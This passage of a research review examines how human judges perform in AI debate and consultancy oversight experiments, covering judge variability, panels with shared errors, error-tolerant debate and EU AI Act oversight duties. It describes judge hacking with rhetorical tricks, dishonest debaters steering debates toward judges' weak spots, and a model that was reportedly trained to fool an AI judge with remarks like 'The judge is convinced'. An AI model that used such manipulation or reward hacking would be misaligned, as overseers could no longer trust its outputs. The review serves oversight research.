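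The published percentages combine all 21 judges, so they don't show how those 15 mistakes were distributed. If three judges made most of them, the cause could be a lasting trait, such as trouble concentrating on dense text. If the mistakes were scattered across the group, passing fatigue would be a better explanation.

### Does debate even out differences between judges?

Individual judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues also got similar overall results with human judges and with several language models as judges, and concluded that debate is "robust to variation in judge skill". If that were true of people in general, the choice of judges would matter much less.

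Chance explains part of the smaller spread in debate scores. Each person judged only about 23 debates and 22 consultancies. If all 21 judges were identical, with an 88% chance of being right in any debate and a 78% chance in any consultancy, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debate and about 9 in consultancy. The debate figure is lower because scores closer to 100% have less room to vary.

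Luck could also hide real differences between judges. If their true accuracy in debates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the spread in their scores would rise only from about 7 points to just over 8. A sample of 21 people is too small to detect that increase.

Selecting similar judges is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two methods, because the same people judged both, and people who think alike should have similar scores in consultancies too. But because of the selection, we can infer little from the result about people who would have failed the screening or never received a referral.

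Most of the extra spread came from consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. A judge who tends to believe experts will usually fail there, while a suspicious judge will do better. In a debate, trusting experts doesn't favour either answer, because the two experts disagree, so debate probably evens out differences in trust. It might still magnify differences in reading ability, since a judge has to follow two lines of argument and notice when one side leaves a point unanswered. That can't be tested well with a group of judges who mostly find long arguments easy to follow.

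### Judges with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited judges with different views on COVID-19. From 650 candidates on Prolific, they chose 34 who held mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, read three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. They could question the AI systems during the rounds.

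Final accuracy was 70.1% in debate and 60.0% in consultancy. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for sceptical ones, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. Before any help from AI, the two groups of judges were almost equally accurate, at about 64% and 61%.

The published counts also allow a comparison between consultants who argued for the truth and those who argued against it.

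| Session | Mainstream judges correct | Sceptical judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the truth | 86% | 82% |
| Consultant argued against the truth | 29% | 47% |
| Debate | 71% | 69% |

As in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges differed most when a single expert was misleading them. Sceptical judges resisted wrong advice more often and lost little accuracy when the advice was right. Perhaps people who doubt the official account of COVID-19 also doubt experts in general, which helps them when an expert is dishonest.

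Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the performance of mainstream and sceptical judges, but the evidence is thin. When they allowed for each person judging several claims, their test of whether debate helped mainstream judges more gave p = 0.13. Their separate analyses of consultancy and debate also used different controls. The consultancy analysis adjusted for judges' politics, and the debate analysis for whether they lived in a city, suburb or rural area. The researchers used judges' familiarity with language models only as a control.

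### Correcting judges or just moving them

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as whether scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The judges came from Prolific, spoke English as their first language and each took part in one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

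Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but the two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started lower, so it had more mistakes to correct.

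A fairer comparison looks separately at the judges who began with the right answer and those who began with the wrong one.

| Judges' first answer | Switched after debate | Switched after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% (19 of 54) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Right | 11% (4 of 38) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Consultancy moved judges from right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse, while debate mostly moved them from wrong answers to right ones. Judges who saw a debate were nearly as willing as those in consultancy to give up a wrong answer but much less willing to give up a right one, so the difference wasn't just that they were harder to persuade.

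Carro and colleagues also divided judges by their initial belief about the general subject. After the debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who started with a false belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with a true one. The first group gained more but remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

Less confident judges seemed to benefit more, by about 4 percentage points, but the difference wasn't significant. The pattern was similar in the COVID-19 experiment. When judges started with low confidence, 77% were right after a debate and 56% after a consultancy, compared with 71% and 63% when they started with high confidence. However, the low-confidence figures come from only about 60 debates and 55 consultancies. Confidence in one answer also isn't a trait, since the same person may be unsure about one topic and very sure about another.

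### Arguments designed to exploit judges

An AI system that learns to win debates might learn to play on a judge's weaknesses instead of being right, which researchers call judge hacking. Liu and colleagues tested whether people are vulnerable to it by instructing language models to use four kinds of rhetorical trick:

- **Anchoring:** organising later arguments around the facts the speaker stated first.
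- **Verbosity:** adding words and supporting detail to make the same overall argument.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as offering only two options when there are more.
- **Jargon:** using legal or forensic terms that add nothing.

The debates were about four detective stories that the judges had not read. One side accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and either side might use a trick. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 3 to 14. The estimated effects of individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

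Oddly, the tricks seemed to help only the second speaker. When neither side used a trick, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 66.9% when the first speaker used one and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half the difference between the last two figures. Only 72 people judged debates without tricks, so the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points, which may explain why the tricks didn't appear to help the first speaker.

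The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if its trick had moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The result therefore shows that people are vulnerable to tricks that already work on some models. Tricks that a debater learns in training could be weaker or much stronger.

### Noticing a trick

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had seemed biased, which the questionnaire defined as style or reasoning that might sway a judge. The 88 people who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who was shown a trick. This difference alone does not show that being able to spot a trick protects people from it.

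Another explanation is possible because judges were asked about bias after choosing a side, and a judge who has just rejected a side has a reason to call it biased. Many people also reported bias in untouched debates (49%, compared with 55% in manipulated ones). Of the 164 people who reported bias in a manipulated debate, 88 named the right side. If all 164 had picked a side at random, about 82 would have been right. Some answered "both" or "not sure", so those who picked a side probably did only somewhat better than guessing. A stronger test would warn a random half of the judges about the tricks beforehand.

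Noticing the trick didn't make judges more accurate either. Those who identified which side had used it named the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. Because the truthful side used tricks as often as the other side, distrusting whoever used one meant rejecting true accusations as well as false ones. An overseer needs to discount the trick but still weigh the evidence presented with it.

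Judges who said they had judged or taken part in debates, or who knew the trick, were no more accurate and no more resistant to it. Judges very familiar with detective stories did worse than those with little familiarity (42% against 58%), but this was one of eight comparisons and only just significant. Irving and Askell hoped researchers could recognise good judges in advance, but asking people about their experience doesn't seem to work.

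Some judges explained their verdicts in writing. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Relying on physical evidence would be easy to teach, but most of the difference came from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks identified the thief. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

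Differences between the stories may also explain an apparent effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The first two stories may have been easier to judge. Six language models did no better on those two, which makes this explanation less likely. Researchers would have to run each story in both orders to settle the question.

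### Confidence in wrong answers

If confident judges were usually right, a developer could act on their verdicts and send the doubtful cases elsewhere. That would have worked in the study by Khan and colleagues. In debates without questions from the judge, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up 65% of the total. In the study by Carro and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time and made up only 28% of the total. In the detective debates, people who chose one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

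These differences probably come more from the task than from the judges. Khan's debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so judges had solid evidence for their confidence. In the detective debates, both sides worked from the same facts, and judges overall did hardly better than guessing (52%). A confidence threshold that works for one kind of question may be useless for another, even with the same judges.

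Consultancy seems particularly likely to produce false confidence. Judges in Carro's consultancies became no more accurate, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Rahman and colleagues measured the match between confidence and accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy, so in consultancy they would have scored better by always answering "50%".

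Online research doesn't reliably help people catch an AI system's mistakes. Recchia and co-authors (2026) had people check answers from a system they knew was usually but not always right. After researching online, people became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. In another of the paper's experiments, seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the system was wrong, but none of the methods tested was better overall.

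This could matter when choosing overseers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, might do more research, and in the study by Nahar and colleagues they were also more confident about every kind of AI answer. We don't know whether their extra research would correct more mistakes or only make them more confident. Researchers could test this by measuring need for cognition, then recording accuracy and confidence before and after the research, separately for right and wrong answers.

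Recchia and co-authors also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and co-authors found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either the model or the people did alone. The reanalysis suggests that the people succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. As models improve, fewer overseers will have that advantage. Apparent skill at oversight may therefore be knowledge of the subject, and a pool of well-informed judges could make a method seem better than it will be for less informed ones.

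### Traits missing from the experiments

The five experiments with a detailed account of their judges recorded quite different things about them.

| Experiment | Judges | Sessions per judge | What the researchers recorded about judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Several, over up to seven months | Debating background, confidence |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 45 | Agreement with others, quality of explanations, confidence |
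| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | About 13 | Views on COVID-19, politics, demographics, familiarity with language models, confidence |
| Carro and colleagues (main debate and consultancy) | 172 | 1 | Belief about the subject, confidence |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 1 | Education, profession, debating experience, familiarity with detective stories and tricks, confidence, reading speed |

None of these accounts mentions testing judges' need for cognition, cognitive reflection or sustained attention, or asking them about dyslexia, ADHD or autism. Liu and colleagues came closest to a cognitive measure by estimating reading speed, but they used it only to exclude 29 people who had read suspiciously fast.

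With 45 sessions from each person, researchers can tell a good judge from a lucky one, but 21 selected people are too few to relate that ability to a trait. When hundreds of people judge once each, researchers can compare groups such as fast and slow readers, but they can't tell whether any individual is reliably good. None of the five experiments tested the same people on two different subjects, so Irving and Askell's question about whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another remains open.

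The data that Liu and colleagues released from the detective debates could give a rough answer about whether judges' reading speed is related to their accuracy. The participants lived in 35 countries, so their reading speeds probably varied more than those of native speakers. Splitting the 369 judges into a slower and a faster half would give an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap of about 15 percentage points. A smaller gap could easily be missed, and time on screen can't distinguish slow reading from long thought.

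A new experiment could first measure judges' reading speed on an unrelated text. If fast readers were right in 88% of debates and slow readers in 78%, researchers would need about 220 people in each group, judging one debate each, to have the same chance of detecting the difference. The experiment should also include consultancies with the same kinds of readers. If slow readers did worse in both, the problem would be reading in general. If they did worse only in debates, debate could be a poor choice for them even if it looks best for a typical pool of judges.

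## Panels of judges and errors that judges share

A developer who worries that some judges read too slowly or trust too easily could assign several people to each question and use the majority answer. This works well when the judges make mistakes on different questions, but it does little about shared error, a mistake that many judges make on the same question, because extra judges mostly add votes for the wrong answer.

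### Three judges with a weak fifth

A judge might be right 90% of the time on 80% of questions but only 10% of the time on the other 20%, perhaps those where the deciding evidence comes at the end of a dense passage. This judge would be right 74% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

Three such judges vote without consulting each other. On a question that suits all three, at least two are right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). On a question that all three find hard, that falls to 2.8% (0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9). If all three find the same fifth of questions hard, the majority is right 78.3% of the time overall, only slightly more often than one judge.

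If the judges' weak fifths never overlap, three-fifths of the questions fall in exactly one judge's weak area. On those questions, the other two judges are both right 81% of the time. In another 1.8% of cases, one of those two is wrong but the weak judge is right, so the majority is right 82.8% of the time. The remaining two-fifths of the questions fall in no judge's weak area, and the panel's average accuracy across all questions is 88.6%.

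The gap between panels with shared and separate weak spots widens to 80 percentage points if an AI system can steer every question into a weak spot. When the judges are all weak on the same fifth of questions, the panel's accuracy falls to 2.8%. This is worse than the 10% each judge would get alone, because voting amplifies whichever answer most judges lean towards. When the judges have separate weak spots, the panel's accuracy falls only to 82.8%.

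In practice, the judges' weak spots would probably overlap a little. If each of three judges struggles on a random fifth of the questions, exactly two struggle on 9.6% of questions and all three on 0.8%.

| Weak fifths of the three judges | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the panel's worst questions | Unanimous verdicts that are right | Questions that any two judges both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
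| The same | 78% | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| Overlapping by chance | 83% | 3% | 96% | 7% |
| Never overlapping | 89% | 83% | 98% | 4% |

If the judges' weaknesses overlap by chance, the panel keeps about half of the gain in average accuracy but loses all its protection against steering, because an AI system only has to find the one question in 125 on which every judge is weak.

Adding judges helps when their weak areas overlap only by chance, and a panel of seven such judges would average 92% accuracy. If all seven were weak on the same fifth of cases, the panel would average 80%. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not help, because the panel would still get that fifth wrong.

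Researchers can estimate how much two judges' errors overlap by counting how often both are wrong on questions with known answers. A hundred questions would usually be enough to tell a rate of 17% from one of 7%.

### One unusual judge on a panel

Suppose two judges are weak on the same fifth of the questions and the third is weak on a different fifth. The panel's average accuracy is still exactly 78.3%. The third vote matters only when the other two judges split, which they do 18% of the time on every kind of question, so the panel benefits from the third judge's overall accuracy but not from that judge's different mistakes. Accuracy rises from 2.8% to 17.2% on the fifth where two judges are weak, but falls from 97.2% to 82.8% on the fifth where only the third is weak.

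So a developer who includes one dyslexic judge in a panel of three and then counts votes shouldn't expect more correct verdicts. The developer would make better use of that judge by rechecking the questions on which the judge dissents alone. In this example, the third judge would disagree with the other two on about 35% of questions and be right in 44% of those cases. Rechecking them all would take a lot of work, but it would catch most of the errors that the other two share.

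Some ways of combining scores would ignore the unusual judge. *RoPoLL* proposes a rule for panels of language models that tolerates up to half of the judges being faulty, whereas a single faulty judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount. The median is a simple rule of this kind. If three judges score an answer 80, 82 and 20, the average is 61 and the median is 80. The median is the better summary if the third judge clicked at random, but the worse one if only the third judge read far enough to find an error in the answer's last paragraph.

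Unanimity can also mislead. *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, that freed the accused if the judges voted unanimously to convict. The standard theory of juries assumes that judges form their views independently, so each extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely. But if somebody can capture the whole court, a unanimous vote may be a sign of capture instead. Judges who are weak on the same fifth of cases pose a milder version of this problem. They are unanimous 73% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts are right only 80% of the time, hardly more often than their verdicts overall.

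### Weak spots as targets

In judge hacking, a debater exploits a weakness that judges share. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) considers this problem in debates where the debaters break a claim into smaller claims. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The argument is theoretical. It requires a jury to be reliable even on the claims it judges worst, if a debater can steer the debate to them, so doing better on average isn't enough. By that standard, the panel whose judges' weak areas overlap by chance is no safer than the one whose judges are all weak on the same fifth of claims.

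Models can learn to fool a judge without being told to. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training language models on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. A model that argued alone learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, partly with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training it against an opponent reduced this behavior.

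The researchers also tried a weaker judge. Adding a third turn, in which the first model replied to its opponent, brought accuracy almost back to what the stronger judge had achieved with two turns. The extra turn might help a human judge less if that judge's weakness is slow reading, because it adds more to read.

### A debate that tolerates some wrong answers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regards human error as a gap in the case for debate. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs to reward the right behaviour. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to relax that condition, so that debate could still work if people are wrong about a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones.

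Irving treats the human judge as a random oracle, a box that takes a question and returns an answer with some element of chance:

H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY means that each question has a probability for every possible answer. An ideal checking procedure would break a hard claim into many small questions and ask the human oracle all of them. That would take far too long, so the debaters direct attention to the parts in dispute. Asking the same question several times exposes the human's random errors. But when an error is systematic, the human keeps giving the same wrong answer, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

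The central assumption is that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions for rejection. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the answer with any other. The only limit is on how many questions the rule can mark:

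Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

If both debaters have unlimited ability and Bob may reject a limited number of the human's answers, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors within that limit. Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe, and her whole case depends on the human's reading of one line of code. Bob rejects that answer and wins. If test results and a separate proof also support the claim, Bob has to undermine all three, which may take more rejections than he is allowed.

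The limit depends heavily on the choice of μ. Suppose people are wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet. A million such questions would include a thousand that people get wrong, and trained debaters might learn to ask only those. The human would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption about normal questions is true. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can find by observing the debaters. But then they have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those questions, however strange they are.

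Bob also can't write out a rule that covers every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start, asking Cliff whether to reject each question, and resetting him after every answer. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal before the debate began.

Commenters on the post also raised the problem of how to choose ε when nobody has the true answers. A reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, which works only if μ is known. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would base the safety margin on how much still allows useful work, with no guarantee that it covers the errors people make.

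The other objection is that Alice can lose a debate on a narrow subject even when the claim is true. If the debate is about whether one particular computer program ever stops running, every relevant question may belong to a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could then reject them all and stay within the limit.

A varied panel could make Irving's assumption easier to satisfy. In the invented example, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right on 20% of questions if all the judges are weak on the same fifth of questions, on about 10% if their weak areas overlap by chance, and on none if they never overlap. Researchers would need to test whether real panels improve by anything like that much. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists several ideas to test, including pooling several raters' responses, weighting them by confidence and letting raters talk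 to each other before they respond.

### Voting and discussion among human judges

Carro and colleagues tried all three with people who had read AI debates about science and technology. To study voting, they sorted 216 judges afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

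Those gains of nearly 20 points compare groups before and after a debate, so they don't measure the benefit of using a group. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, only about a point more often than individuals in a largely overlapping set of judges, who were right 61.3% of the time. If three judges, each as accurate as those individuals, made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. Shared errors among people who read the same debate would explain the shortfall, but with only 72 groups it could also be chance. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence amounted to two groups.

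Carro and colleagues asked all the judges about the general subject beforehand, and in half of the groups, a majority held a false belief about it.

| Belief held by most of the group | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| False | 19.4% | 41.7% |

Individual judges with the same beliefs had reached 70% and 44%, so voting seems to have mainly helped groups that were already well informed. A majority that shared a false belief could still outvote a member who knew better.

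In another experiment, discussion did not make people more accurate. After the debate, 127 people gave a verdict, then talked it over in a chat room for three to ten minutes while a researcher posted neutral prompts to keep everyone involved. Seven people switched from the right answer to the wrong one and six switched the other way, so accuracy stayed at about 62%, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people each deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Three more of them were right afterwards, which raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%.

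Short discussions have worked better on other kinds of questions. Navajas and co-authors (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a live event for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had groups of five agree on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the individual ones. This may be partly because people can combine a high estimate and a low one into one better than either, while two opposing statements have no useful midpoint.

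Carro's evidence that diversity helps comes from panels of language models, because the researchers didn't measure how differently the people in their human groups thought. They instructed each model to hold a true or false belief about the subject, showed it a debate and then had the panel deliberate. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during deliberation, while mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

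The mixed panels also handled disagreement better. A judge who was alone in having the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time in panels of three copies of the same model, but 18.7% of the time in mixed panels of three. A judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time in the same-model panels and 25.8% of the time in the mixed ones.

But the mixed panels used five different models, and each judge also had a persona with a randomly chosen race, gender, religion, political affiliation and disability status. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these two changes helped. A model told to be "a physically-disabled person" is also a poor stand-in for a disabled judge, so the result is not evidence about panels of people who think differently.

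### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for varied groups also comes from simulated agents. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, arranged random values around a ring and had simulated problem solvers look for the highest. Each solver searched for better points using its own set of step sizes. Group members took turns, each starting from the best point found so far. Randomly chosen groups did better on average than groups of the best individual solvers, a result that became known as "diversity trumps ability". The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

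In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) disputed the claim that diversity trumps ability, arguing that the accompanying theorem has little content once its assumptions are clear and that the simulation mainly shows the benefit of randomness. Grim, Singer and co-authors (2019) varied the ring of values that the simulated solvers search. They found that groups of the best solvers could outperform more diverse groups when neighbouring points had related values, so that skill on one problem carried over to similar ones.

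Even where the simulation's result holds, it transfers poorly to judging. Every simulated solver recognises a higher value as soon as anyone finds it, so one unusual member can improve the whole group's result. A judge who notices a flaw has only one vote, and the other judges may not agree that it is a flaw.

Variety on a panel can still make up for somewhat lower individual accuracy. In the invented example, suppose each judge with a separate weak fifth is right only 82% of the time on the other questions. Each then averages about 68%, but their majority is right 79% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three judges who average 74% and share a weak fifth. If the 82% drops to 80%, the varied panel's majority is right less often than the other panel's.

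*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (Keck and Tang, 2020) provides some of the most relevant evidence from people. Keck and Tang asked participants to date historical events, forecast football results and guess people's weight from photographs. They told some participants to rely on intuition and others to think analytically. In all three studies, averaging intuitive and analytical estimates gave more accurate results than averaging estimates of one kind, as expected if the two ways of thinking lead to different errors. However, the difference in thinking came from instructions, and people who habitually think in different ways may not differ as neatly.

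Studies that measured habitual cognitive style have mostly looked at teamwork. Aggarwal, Woolley and co-authors (2019) gave 98 teams a questionnaire on whether members tend to think in words, pictures or spatial relations. Teams with a moderate mix of styles performed better across a range of tasks than teams with very similar or very mixed styles. Aggarwal and Woolley (2013) found that teams with mixed styles had more trouble agreeing on how to approach a building task, which was associated with more errors. Judges who vote separately don't need to agree on an approach, so they might avoid this problem, but they would face it if a developer asked them to deliberate.

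Recruiting for demographic variety is unlikely to be a good substitute. In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) found that mixing social groups improves an average estimate only when group membership makes at least a moderate difference to people's estimates and the groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the truth. Their surveys suggested that real questions rarely meet both conditions.

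A panel that mixes fast and slow readers should do better than a uniform one if slow readers miss evidence at the end of a debate and fast readers miss qualifications that they skimmed. Mixing them would achieve little if both groups are swayed by the same confident tone. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of reader the same debates and checking whether a fast and a slow reader are both wrong on the same debate less often than two readers of the same speed, after allowing for each person's accuracy.

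## Whether the findings carry over to working overseers

Debate helped judges in experiments, but whether it would help the staff who check AI systems' work is still unknown. Most of the judges were students or online volunteers, and many judged only one debate. An overseer usually knows the subject and may check the same system every day for years.

### People who check AI systems at work

Programmers who use coding agents are one group of working overseers. The agent plans a change to a program, edits the files and runs tests, and the programmer decides whether to keep the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that programmers have to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. People who have to approve one request after another can stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called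 "approval fatigue".

Hospitals may divide the work of overseeing AI between several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer who watches for a decline in the AI's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining. Only the radiologist's job closely resembles that of a judge in a debate experiment. Content moderators do similar work when they review posts that software has flagged.

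Debate experiments usually keep judges ignorant of the subject so that the debaters know more. An overseer's knowledge should help them catch errors that a volunteer would miss. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts also relied too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

The stakes and workload also differ. A volunteer who picks the wrong answer loses a small bonus at most, whereas a radiologist's mistake can harm a patient. The higher stakes are a reason to be careful, but a long queue of cases may leave no time for it. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with two-thirds of them. They propose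 having a submarine's computers estimate how busy the crew is, from signs such as depth and the number of nearby ships, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. They haven't tested the idea yet.

Deployed AI systems are also wrong much less often than a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of correct outputs and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, 86% of the overseer's objections are justified. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, only 11% of the objections are justified, and colleagues may start to ignore them.

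The lower error rate also raises the overseer's accuracy from 75% to 89%, although they still miss 40% of the errors. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Accuracy is the main result of most debate experiments, but an employer would learn more from seeing separately what share of errors judges catch and what share of correct outputs they wrongly reject.

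### What EU law asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight a duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the main provision, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to the job must be able to:

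- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't require the two to be likely to make different mistakes, so both could confirm the same wrong match.

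Deployers, the organisations that use a system, choose its overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to pick people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions reading speed or attention. "Support" could plausibly include extra time or a clearer layout for a slow reader. An employer who chose overseers with a timed reading test might also have to defend it under a separate EU directive, which requires reasonable accommodation for disabled workers.

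These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

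Technical standards could eventually define competent oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development. For now, employers have to decide what makes an overseer competent, and experiments on judges are among the few guides they have.

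### Reweighting a result for a different group

Statisticians have a simple method for applying an experiment's result to a different group of people. In an invented case, debate raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with consultancy, for judges who readily trust experts. It makes no difference for judges who don't. To estimate the effect for any group, multiply the effect on each kind of person by that kind's share of the group and add the results:

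effect in the group = (share who are trusting × effect on them) + (share who are not × effect on them)

Suppose debate adds 10 points for trusting people and none for others. If 30% of the volunteers in an experiment are trusting, debate adds 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 points on average. If 70% of a company's overseers are trusting, the same debates would add 7 points on average. A manager who read only the experiment's average might decide that 3 points weren't worth the extra reading.

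Cole and Stuart applied the method to a real American trial in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2010). In the trial, a combination of HIV drugs cut the rate of AIDS or death by 49%. When Cole and Stuart reweighted the participants by age, sex and race to match the people who became infected with HIV in the United States in 2006, the estimated reduction fell to 43%, and its margin of error widened until it just reached zero.

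With 400 volunteers split evenly between debate and consultancy, and accuracy of around 70%, the invented 3-point effect would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The reweighted 7-point effect would have a margin of about 12 points, because it depends mostly on the 120 trusting volunteers, the smaller group. Recruiting 280 trusting volunteers and 120 others instead, to match the overseers, would bring the margin back to about 9 points.

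Researchers could try this with Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, in which debate added about 15 points for mainstream judges, nearly 5 for sceptical ones and 10 overall. If 90% of a health agency's overseers held mainstream views, the weighted average would be about 14 points. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, in which case 10 points is the better estimate for everyone.

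### When reweighting fails

The method can't work if nobody measured the trait that matters. In the invented case, researchers who didn't record trust would know only that debate added 3 points on average. Every row of this table is consistent with that result.

| Effect on trusting judges | Effect on other judges | Average for volunteers (30% trusting) | Average for overseers (70% trusting) |
|---|---|---|---|
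| +10 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 0 | +4.3 | +3 | +1.3 |
| −4 | +6 | +3 | −1 |

In the last row, a method that helped volunteers would make the overseers worse. Recruiting thousands more volunteers would measure the 3 points more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. Matching the volunteers to the overseers by age and sex would help only if trust varied with age and sex. The main debate experiments didn't record need for cognition, attention or dyslexia, so nobody can reweight their results by those traits.

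Reweighting also fails when a group is missing from the experiment, because there is no measured effect to multiply by the group's share. For example, hardly any of the judges questioned by Khan and colleagues found longer arguments harder to judge. If 20% of a company's overseers struggle with long text, and debate could change their results by anything from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 20, this group alone could raise or lower the company's overall result by up to 4 points. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming that the missing people resemble the rest.

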